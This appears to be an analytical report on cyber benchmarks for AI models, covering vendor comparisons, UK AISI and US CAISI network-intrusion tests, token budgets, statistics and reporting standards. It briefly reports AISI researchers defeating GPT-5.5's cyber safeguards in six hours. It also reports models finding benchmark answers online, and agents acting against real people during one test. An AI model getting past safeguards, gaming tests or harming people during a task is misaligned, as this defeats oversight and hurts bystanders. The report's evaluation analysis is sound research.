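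The method used to confirm a flaw also tends to change with the language, from sanitizers for memory errors in C to human judgement for missing access checks in Python web code. A sanitizer would not confirm plausible but wrong reports, but a human reviewer might accept some of them. A model that often makes such reports could therefore rank differently in C and Python even if it were equally good at finding flaws in both.

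### A transfer check on 21 cases

After finishing the main Georgian tests on TypeScript code, Galea Curmi and Wilde tried their harness on 21 C and C++ cases they chose from CyberGym. They gave four models the file that contained each flaw, but no description of the flaw. The table shows how many flaws each model found.

| Model | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt and call graph |
|---|---|---|
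| Composer-2.5 | 17 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 | 15 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8 | 10 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4 | 5 |

With the engineered prompt, the four models finished in the same order as on the TypeScript code. This is some evidence that a ranking can hold in another language when the harness stays the same, but it is limited because two of the models were much weaker than the others, so only the order of Composer and GPT-5.5 was in much doubt. Those two were three cases apart. The check did not include GLM-5.3 or Claude Opus 5, whose ranks differ most between Georgian's test and Semgrep's.

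Adding the call graph to the engineered prompt helped all four models slightly in C and C++, but only Gemma in TypeScript. The gains of one or two cases are too small to show that the graph is more useful in C and C++. The scoring also differed, since the TypeScript test counted every confirmed flaw in a code base and the C and C++ test looked for one known flaw in a given file. The C and C++ flaws were also public, so the models might have seen them in training.

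### What a fair comparison would need

To isolate the effect of language, a test would have to use the same types of flaw in every language, in programs of similar size and complexity. A tester could write the same application in Python, Java and TypeScript, with the same access checks missing from each version. The share of vulnerable samples, the labelling method and the age of the flaws would also have to match. Each model would need the same harness, budget and number of runs in every language.

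None of the studies above does all of this. Pushkar and colleagues kept the file length, the number of flaws and the procedure the same, but not the types of flaw. Li and colleagues came close to matching one type of flaw, but in different projects. Galea Curmi and Wilde kept the models and the harness but changed the scoring. Even tests that include several languages are unusual, according to *A systematic literature Review for Transformer-based Software Vulnerability detection* (2026). Endor Labs covered six languages but only eight projects, so a difference between two languages could simply be a difference between two projects.

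Such a test could never cover every kind of flaw, because ordinary Python code can't contain most of the memory errors found in C. This may not matter to a company that maintains C software, because it needs to know which model finds the flaws that C programs have. A good test on C code can show that, even if it can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of the flaws. The separation matters when someone uses the result to claim that a model is better at finding vulnerabilities in general.

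Several first-place claims are based on a single language or a closely related pair. Z.ai calls GLM-5.3 "state of the art" based on CyberGym, which uses C and C++. GLM-5.3 also ranked first in Georgian's test on one TypeScript code base, and Kolega.Dev ranked first in RealVuln on small Python applications.

Language alone does not explain why GLM-5.3's rank varies so much. The model did well in both C/C++ and TypeScript but came near the bottom when Semgrep tested models on finding missing access checks.

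## Government cyber tests: the UK AI Security Institute

Vendors mostly test how well models detect flaws in code, while governments mostly test how well models attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a model a target and records whether the model breaks in. The two skills overlap because an attacker has to find weaknesses, but a model gets no credit in AISI's tests for listing flaws it doesn't need to break in.

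### Isolated tasks and simulated networks

In AISI's isolated tasks, often called capture-the-flag challenges, a model must exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system to obtain hidden text called the flag. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes 95 such tasks at four difficulty levels, covering skills such as cryptography, web exploitation and vulnerability research.

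AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must get through from start to finish. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" imitates a network with industrial control systems.

Reliability matters much more in a chain of steps than in a detection test. A model that finds 95% of the flaws on a list has a recall of 95%, but a model with a 95% chance of passing each of 32 steps, and no retries, would complete the chain only 19% of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). At 98% per step, it would finish 52% of the time. Real models can retry, but a small improvement in reliability per step can still greatly increase the number of completed runs.

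In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level isolated tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It did not complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

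OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon came close to these results. Digital Watch reports that it scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. All four figures fit whole numbers of successes out of 105, which would mean 21 tasks with five attempts each. If so, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by three attempts. Mythos Preview would have come first with the 73% that AISI had published in April. AISI may have changed the tasks or run the model again, but Mythos Preview's score changed by more than the gap between the two models.

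### Two in ten and three in ten

On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, as Digital Today reported, one fewer than Mythos Preview. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often a model would succeed over hundreds of attempts. A 95% confidence interval shows how rough. Testers calculate it by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. One common formula, the Wilson interval, suits small samples:

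interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of attempts that succeeded, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96. For three successes in ten, this gives (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or 11% to 60%.

| Model on The Last Ones | Completed runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, as first reported | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% |
| GPT-5.5, in a later AISI post | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
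| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |

The intervals for two and three successes overlap almost entirely, so these results are not enough to rank the models. Even two identical models, each with a 25% chance of success per attempt, would get different scores about four times in five. A tester would need about 290 attempts with each model to have a good chance of telling a true success rate of 20% from one of 30%.

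AISI's later post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gives GPT-5.5 three successes in ten, one more than the earlier figure, and does not explain the change. The extra success puts GPT-5.5 level with the first version of Mythos Preview.

Ten attempts can still show a government that a model is able to take over a network like this, because one success is enough. The average number of steps completed also gives more information than a count of completed runs, because it distinguishes a model that fails at step 30 from one that fails at step 5. Even with more attempts, the test would cover only one network, The Last Ones, and a model that is reliably better on it could be worse on others.

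### Two checkpoints of Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave AISI two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, which are versions of the model saved at different points in its training. The newer one completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

The improvement on The Last Ones could be luck. If chance alone divided the nine successes between the two sets of ten attempts, a gap of three or more would occur about 37% of the time. The results on Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely. AISI treats the improvement as real and says that a model can become notably more capable without a new release.

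A ranking that lists only "Mythos Preview" is therefore ambiguous. The model would look level with GPT-5.5 if the comparison used the first checkpoint, but would have twice as many successes if it used the newer one. Vendors face the same problem when a developer updates a hosted model without changing its name, and they may have no way to tell that it has changed.

### What a larger token budget does

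AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets than testers normally allow. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens spent on each attempt. Every doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points:

success at budget T = success at budget T₀ + k × log₂(T / T₀)

Here k is the gain in success rate each time the token budget doubles. AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes about 4.6 doublings, so k is about 5.4 percentage points. With 10 million tokens, this model would succeed 17.5% of the time.

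Suppose a tester gives this model 50 million tokens and a rival 10 million. The rival scores 22% and appears to lose by eight points. If the rival gained as much as this model from each doubling of the token budget, it would reach 34.5% with 50 million tokens and win. AISI's real results suggest an effect of this size is plausible, because models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

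A reader can't correct for the difference with the formula alone, because k varies between models. AISI and Irregular found that newer models made better use of large budgets than older ones, so an older model that leads at a small budget could fall behind at a large one.

A cap on tokens can give one model a lead that disappears at larger token budgets. AISI's six longest isolated tasks would each take an expert more than eight hours. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, while GPT-5.5 did so consistently for only five. Without the cap, GPT-5.5 also completed the sixth on every attempt.

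AISI deliberately uses the low cap when it estimates time horizons. A time horizon here is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their time horizons. Capping the budget helps AISI track progress over the years, but it understates what a well-funded attacker could do.

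Even 50 million tokens may be too few. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied ten models on 71 of AISI's isolated tasks, and all ten were still improving when they reached that limit. The threshold for "still improving" was low, at one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the other two, Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early, apparently because it could get no further, and the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint levelled off after completing most of the steps.

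McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, recommend publishing success rates across a range of budgets and comparing models at the same budgets. This need not be very expensive. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of 95 tasks would cost less than $5,000 per model.

### Public versions and versions without safeguards

The safeguards developers add to public models can block security requests, and a blocked attempt looks like a failure. Suppose a model could solve 70% of a set of tasks but its public version refuses a third of them, regardless of difficulty. It would score about 47% and rank below a model that solves 50% and never refuses. If a provider instead passed some requests to a weaker model, the tester might unknowingly score the weaker model's answers.

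Newer models may refuse more requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests when it tested attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests use forbidden requests, so the figures do not show how often either model would refuse an honest vendor's benchmark. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk, so two companies testing the same public model could get different results.

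Governments can often avoid this problem. In May 2026 CAISI, AISI's US counterpart, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (ExecutiveGov, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). The companies provide models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

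Vendors usually get the public version of a model, if there is one. GPT-5.5 was available to anyone through ChatGPT when AISI's results came out, but The Decoder reported that only about 50 companies had access to Mythos Preview in April. Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Claude Security. A vendor's table can therefore combine models accessed in very different ways, while a government can ask developers for similar access to each.

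Even the versions of models that governments test may refuse some requests. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), developers turned off the separate filters around Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but the models still had the tendency to refuse that they learned in training. CAISI separately tested public versions of several models on ten tasks that required building an attack. It counted how many messages each model exchanged before it refused or a filter stopped it, and found that GLM-5.2 never refused.

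Governments test models without safeguards because people can get around the safeguards. AISI's researchers needed six hours to develop a method that defeated all of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model themselves.

### Zero Energy and the newest results

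By late 2026, The Last Ones had become too easy to separate the best models. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, without safeguards or human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

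| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |

Success rates don't show which of these two models is better, because their 95% intervals overlap almost entirely (76% to 100% and 74% to 100%). Time and cost are more useful for comparison, because GPT-6.2 Astra typically took less than half as long and cost less than half as much as GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's success rate also excludes any unfinished runs, and would be lower if AISI counted them as failures.

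Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error in the range gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching for intruders. The result is still strong evidence of progress since GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* supports this conclusion with separate tests, in which GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in real software that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed.

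On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, had roughly matched Mythos 5 on three other new ranges. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Mythos 5 dates from June and Kimi K3.1 Pro from October, which fits AISI's July estimate that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks.

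Internet access is another part of the harness that can change a score. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a task from a public benchmark by finding the answer online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI tightened its controls on internet access after agents acted against real people during a test. AISI's scores from before and after the change may therefore not be fully comparable.

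### How AISI and CAISI report their tests

AISI and CAISI both use fairly simple harnesses and say more about their limits than most vendors do, but they measure budgets differently. The table compares AISI's spring 2026 results with CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | A simple agent | The standard agent in Inspect, AISI's testing software, adapted for one benchmark |
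| Budget per attempt | 2.5 million, 50 million or 100 million tokens, depending on the test | 1 million weighted tokens, or 300 messages |
| Number of attempts | Usually 5 per isolated task, and 5 or 10 per network at the full budget | Not stated for the cyber benchmarks |
| Uncertainty | For networks, the range from the worst run to the best | Standard errors |

To calculate weighted tokens, CAISI counts each output token in full, each new input token at 23%, and every input token, including repeats, at a further 2%. Agents constantly reread their earlier work, so repeats usually make up most of the total. For example, a run with 200,000 output tokens and 20 million input tokens, of which 500,000 are new, uses 200,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 715,000 weighted tokens by CAISI's method, which is within its limit of 1 million. The same run uses 20.2 million tokens by AISI's method. AISI's limit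 of 50 million could therefore allow much less than 50 times as much work as CAISI's.

In CAISI's results, which of the two leading models came first depended on the type of task. The ExploitBench benchmark gives a model a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with the fix, and scores how powerful an attack it can build. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. On capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5.5 led 70.5% to 65.6%. That lead is only about 1.3 times the standard error of the difference, so it could easily be chance. Mythos Preview's lead on ExploitBench is far too large to be chance, but because the benchmark supplies the flaw, it is evidence of skill at building attacks rather than finding flaws.

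A government tester's scores can also change without explanation. In its July report, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Later that month, AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly scored it at 24% on the same benchmark. A standard error covers only chance variation within one setup, so it doesn't account for changes to the setup.

The joint assessment compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 and the best US models. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the network once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it six and seven times. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 had scored almost the same in Semgrep's July test, which measured a much narrower skill, finding missing access checks.

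### No count of false alarms

None of these AISI and CAISI tests measures false alarms. In the isolated tasks that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the harness gave the model feedback on whether it had succeeded, and one correct answer earned full credit regardless of how many wrong answers came before it. On The Last Ones, the scoring did not penalise actions that would set off security alerts in a real company.

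This is reasonable for a test of a model's ability to attack. An attacker can try ten ideas and needs only one to work. Capturing a flag or taking over a network also proves that the weakness was real. But a developer who receives ten reports from a model has to check them all, including the nine that are wrong. So AISI's and CAISI's scores can't show how many false reports a model such as Mythos Preview would send a maintainer for each real flaw.

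On five benchmarks outside security, McFadyen and colleagues found that allowing more than one answer raised average scores by 6 to 17 percentage points over the first answer alone. They did not make this comparison for the cyber tasks. If AISI published the share of tasks each model solved with its first answer and the number of wrong answers it gave, readers would have at least a rough idea of how often a model is confident and wrong.

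## Reporting standards that already exist

Governments, researchers and industry groups have written rules for reporting tests of AI models and security products. None of those below requires a security company to disclose anything when it compares models in a blog post. The AI rules mostly cover developers' own safety tests, and most of the security product rules were written before language models could search code.

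### NIST's draft on benchmark tests

The closest fit for vendors' comparisons is AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. CAISI does not seem to have published a final version. The guide is voluntary, and its intended readers include outside testers as well as developers, so a company like Semgrep could follow it.

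The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, discusses each practice. Under these practices, testers should document their settings, quantify uncertainty, consider publishing the result for each test item as well as the total, and qualify their claims. The draft also describes releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice.

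The draft gives four principles for designing a test: comparability, external validity (whether the results hold outside the test), cost control and getting the best performance from each model. These can conflict. Putting every model in the same harness makes the results more comparable, but it may hold back a model that works better in another one. In SWE-Test, for example, Qwen3.7-Max passed tasks only in harnesses other than Terminus 2, so a tester who used Terminus 2 for every model would have learned very little about Qwen3.7-Max. Testers therefore have to say which principle they put first.

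The Princeton researchers' main criticism is that the draft treats the number of trials per item as a setting, mainly a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They ran 14 leading models five times on each task and found that average accuracy rose steadily from early 2024 to late 2025, while reliability barely improved. Their benchmarks included simulated customer service, so the gap may be a different size in vulnerability finding. But results also varied widely between runs in Georgian's and Semgrep's tests, which supports requiring repetition.

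Repetition cannot remove all the uncertainty, however. The draft distinguishes two sources of chance in a score. A model may do differently on the same item each time, and the items are only a sample of those the tester could have used. For n independent items, each run k times:

variance of the score = B/n + W/(n × k)

B is the variance in the model's success rate between items, and W is the average variance between runs on the same item. Suppose two models both score 70% on 100 flaws. The first finds the same 70 every time, so B is 0.21 and W is 0. The second has a 70% chance of finding each flaw, so B is 0 and W is 0.21. After one run, both scores have a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. After five runs, the second model's standard error falls to 2.0 points, but the first model's is still 4.6, because only a larger sample of flaws would reduce it. Georgian's 48 runs all searched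 one code base, so a hundred more would not show how the models rank on a different one.

Other official guidance on agents is still being developed. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testers, published practices for automated tests that did not cover tests of agents. The network says agents raise further questions about reliability, scaffolding and the test environment, and refers readers to AI 800-2 and other guides. In August, CAISI's parent agency opened a second draft, AI 200-2, for comment until 6 October. It covers a testing framework called TEVV-Athlon.

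### Rules for developers' own safety tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a standard for the reports that AI developers publish with new models. It covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and there seems to be no equivalent for cyber tests. Its three lead authors, working separately, started from an earlier checklist, then revised the result after outside experts reviewed it. Among other things, a report should identify the version of the model tested, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the origin of the answer key and the number of runs.

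A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for partly satisfying it and none for missing it. The grades for each criterion are more useful than the total, which can conceal a serious omission. With ten criteria, a report that partly satisfies all of them scores 5, the same as a report that fully satisfies five and misses the rest. If the missed criteria include the number of runs and the harness, the second report is much less useful to someone reading a vulnerability comparison.

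STREAM is voluntary, and little is known about its effect. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared it with the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had gaps, particularly in giving examples of test material and listing the conditions under which the model worked. Because the developers published these reports before STREAM existed, the comparison is only a baseline for measuring the standard's effect.

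Much of STREAM would transfer to cyber tests with few changes, but false alarms would need new criteria. A multiple-choice biology question takes one answer, while a model searching a code base can file any number of reports. A cyber version would need rules for counting wrong reports, duplicates, and reports of real flaws missing from the answer key.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight. *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for developers of the most advanced models, those that pose what EU law calls systemic risk. Signing is optional, but according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that developers who follow the code comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires them to evaluate their models. Developers who do not sign must demonstrate compliance another way. The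 European Commission could begin enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The code's Appendix 3.2 covers the harness. Signatories must test a model with methods that are good enough to avoid underestimating it and that match what a likely attacker could do. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the code's examples, which include scaffolding, tools, prompts, extra training and the computing power a model may use during the test. In its review of eight developers, the institute found reports of flexible token limits for cyber evaluations. For each evaluation, a signatory's report to the EU's AI Office must also explain how the test worked and was scored, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, though the public may see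 only a summary.

Appendix 3.5 requires evaluations by independent outsiders, with two exemptions. One applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The other, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, applies when a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, which depends partly on comparable benchmark results. The choice of benchmark therefore has legal consequences. For example, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same score on CyberGym but very different scores on Semgrep's benchmark. A regulator who accepted CyberGym alone as proof of similarity could exempt a model from outside testing based on a benchmark that does not cover web applications.

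### A checklist for benchmark builders

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is voluntary and meant for makers of AI agent benchmarks. Unlike STREAM and the EU code, which cover how results are reported, the checklist covers the benchmark itself. Its three parts deal with whether a task requires the skill it is supposed to test, whether the scoring recognises success correctly, and whether the benchmark's makers report its weaknesses.

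The researchers applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks and found faults that could distort an agent's measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms. One customer-service benchmark, for example, counted some empty replies as successes. They also used the checklist to improve CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known flaws in web applications, and reduced its overestimate of performance by a third. Of the AI standards discussed here, the checklist has the clearest evidence of a practical effect, although that evidence comes from the researchers who wrote it.

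One of its reporting items is that benchmark makers should publish the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. This would be particularly useful for vulnerability detection tests, where the equivalent is a program that labels every sample "vulnerable". Publishing that program's score takes almost no work, and would have warned readers that neither AISLE's first FreeBSD test nor Lira and colleagues' test could detect false alarms.

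### Older rules for testing security products

Antivirus companies had similar arguments long before language models. In 2008, vendors and testing laboratories founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO). Its *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) sets out how testers and vendors should behave. A tester who wants AMTSO to confirm compliance notifies vendors before the test, discloses conflicts of interest and funding, and gives vendors a way to dispute results. No law requires this, but testers are under pressure to comply because AMTSO publishes details of the tests that follow its standard.

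The tester also has to write a test plan, and AMTSO's *Test Plan Template and Usage Directions* (2020) provides the structure. Publishing the plan in advance commits the tester to a scoring method. Such a plan would have helped RealVuln, in which Kolega.Dev's scanner came first on F3 but sixth on F1. Its makers gave reasons for preferring F3 and may well have chosen it before they saw any results, but readers can't verify that without a dated plan.

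Vendors outnumber testers in AMTSO, which has caused disputes. Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, reports that some testers left for this reason and that several later rejoined. NSS Labs, a testing company and AMTSO member, brought an antitrust case against AMTSO and the vendors CrowdStrike, ESET and Symantec. The case was dismissed, and NSS Labs closed soon afterwards. The dismissal does not settle whether vendors had too much influence, but the dispute is a reason for caution about letting AI security companies write the rules for their own comparisons. However, a standard written without these companies might miss practical problems that only they know about, and they would have less reason to follow it.

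MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, tests security products in its ATT&CK Evaluations. Its staff imitate the methods of known attackers and record which steps each product detects. Vendors take part voluntarily. MITRE publishes the results but does not rank the products, so that buyers can look for the strengths they need.

Vendors made their own rankings from MITRE's evaluation data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) reported that Microsoft used its position to promote its product. Palo Alto Networks advertised "100% technique-level detections" in two successive rounds, meaning its product identified the specific method behind every step. A Forrester analyst quoted by SecurityWeek said that a vendor claiming 100% had probably shown only its favourable results, used settings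 that no real customer would use, or treated the exercise as a contest. MITRE did not test for false alarms until 2024.

Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round of the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations, so buyers could not use it to compare some of the best-known products. SentinelOne (2025) said it wanted to prioritize its own product and engineering work, and Palo Alto Networks gave a similar reason. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* also cites market conditions and investment elsewhere. Another reason, which none of the companies gave, may be that a vendor with two perfect results can only equal them or do worse. Techzine counted 30 participants in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025.

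Vendors therefore claimed to have won even though there was no ranking, and because participation was voluntary, they could leave when it suited them. Withdrawal is less of a problem for comparisons of language models, because anyone with access to a model can usually test it without its developer's cooperation. However, access to Mythos was restricted, and some security products' licences forbid publishing comparisons.

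NIST's Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE), first held in 2008, is the closest precedent for these comparisons because it tested tools that look for flaws in source code. Toolmakers volunteered, ran their tools on programs NIST had chosen and sent in the warnings, which researchers then analysed. NIST called it an exposition because it was not a competition, and warned readers not to use the results to pick the best tool.

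SATE's researchers could not check every warning, so they checked a random sample and also looked for warnings that matched flaws experts had found by hand or flaws with public CVE identifiers. The random sample can be used to estimate precision, and the known flaws recall. Most vendors have the resources to check a random sample. If a scanner produces 5,000 warnings and reviewers find that 30 of a random 100 are correct, its precision is about 30%, give or take nine points. AISLE could have checked a random sample of the findings from its FreeBSD kernel scan, in addition to the ones its system ranked highest.

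### The US bills of late 2026

Three proposals in Congress would make some evaluations compulsory. As of 4 December 2026, none was law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe a common structure in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up an evaluation system for advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
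|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Status | Proposed | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who would test | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or public use |

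The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported that it proposed audits and transparency reports. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that it also proposed model cards and incident reports. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, is not formally a sponsor of the revised version. The date of the MONITOR Act comes from Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service.

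Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act to be the strongest of the three, and it is the only one that currently has sponsors from both parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, lists safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency, with civil penalties for violations. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

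Government evaluators would have no product to sell, so they would avoid the conflict of interest that affects most comparisons in this field. Independent organisations might have a weaker form of that conflict if developers choose and pay them, as companies do with financial auditors. But independence doesn't ensure good methods. AISI and CAISI have no scanner to promote, yet their cyber scores have changed without explanation.

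Whoever does the testing, the results would depend heavily on details such as the token budget and the number of runs, which the regulator would have to settle. The SAFE AI Act would also give CAISI, which wrote AI 800-2, powers over developers, so its voluntary practices could become the basis for binding ones. Most of the act's measures would start only after 18 months, so not before mid-2028 even if Congress passed it immediately. Hashim and colleagues also report that the White House's SI Force told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors sooner, by 31 December 2026.

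These proposals all concern the developers of frontier models, so a scanner company could still publish a comparison based on a single run, with no list of flaws or count of false alarms.

### The rules applied to a vendor's post

The table lists seven facts a reader needs to interpret a comparison and, for each, the existing rules that come closest to requiring it. It omits the US bills because they would leave such details to a regulator.

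| Fact to report | Closest existing rule | Limit for vendors' comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | *STREAM (ChemBio)* and the EU code | Both are for developers, who know which version they tested; a vendor using a hosted model may not |
| Harness | The EU code's Appendix 3.2; the settings that NIST's draft says to document | The code does not apply to vendors, and the draft is voluntary |
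| Budget | The EU code, which names computing power during the test; cost control in NIST's draft | Neither sets a common budget for comparisons |
| Number of runs | *STREAM (ChemBio)*; trials per item in NIST's draft | NIST's draft treats repetition as a trade-off with cost |
| Source of the ground truth | *STREAM (ChemBio)* and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Neither was written for lists pooled from vendors' own findings |
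| False alarms | The checklist's trivial agent; MITRE's tests since 2024 | The trivial agent exposes a test that ignores false alarms but does not say how to count them |
| Tester's interests | AMTSO's protocol; outside evaluators under the EU code | AMTSO's protocol is for tests of anti-malware products |

Semgrep's post of 14 August 2026, *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results …*, shows what NIST's draft would change. The post reports an automated benchmark and appeared more than six months after the draft. It already does some of what the draft recommends, giving precision and recall as well as F1 and warning that a small difference in scores might be ordinary variation.

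To follow the draft's practice of documenting settings, Semgrep would have had to report the number of runs and the number of flaws on the list for each model. In the headline comparison, Opus 4.8's recall fits a single run on 119 flaws, but GLM-5.3's 13.9% does not, because finding 16 flaws would give 13.4% and finding 17 would give 14.3%. Semgrep therefore seems to have scored the two models on different lists or over different numbers of runs. Either could be reasonable, but readers need to know which it was.

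The post would also have needed a measure of uncertainty. If Opus 4.8 found 17 of 119 flaws in one run, the 95% Wilson interval for its recall is about 9% to 22%. That interval doesn't account for the similarity between flaws in the same code base, so the uncertainty about other code is probably greater.

Results for each flaw would show whether two models found the same ones. On the same day GLM-5.2 found about 19 flaws. If 16 of those were also among Opus 4.8's 17, the two models would differ on only four flaws: three that only GLM-5.2 found and one that only Opus found. Semgrep could number the flaws instead of naming them, which would keep the answers out of future training data. Transcripts are harder to publish safely because they reveal where the flaws are. But even a few, from flaws that Semgrep was willing to remove from the test, would help show whether GLM-5.3 had read the vulnerable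 code and misjudged it or had never opened the file.

The headline would also have to change. "Opus 4.8-level" is fair, because GLM-5.3 and Opus 4.8 had almost the same F1, but "cybersecurity results" is much too broad for a test of one type of flaw in four code bases. A qualified headline would be "GLM-5.3 matched Opus 4.8 at finding missing access checks on Semgrep's benchmark."

Most of these additions require only information that Semgrep already had. Extra runs would have added little cost, since Semgrep reported a cost of $17.61 for one run of Opus 4.8, and four more would have come to about $70.

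## What the cases have in common, and a minimum report

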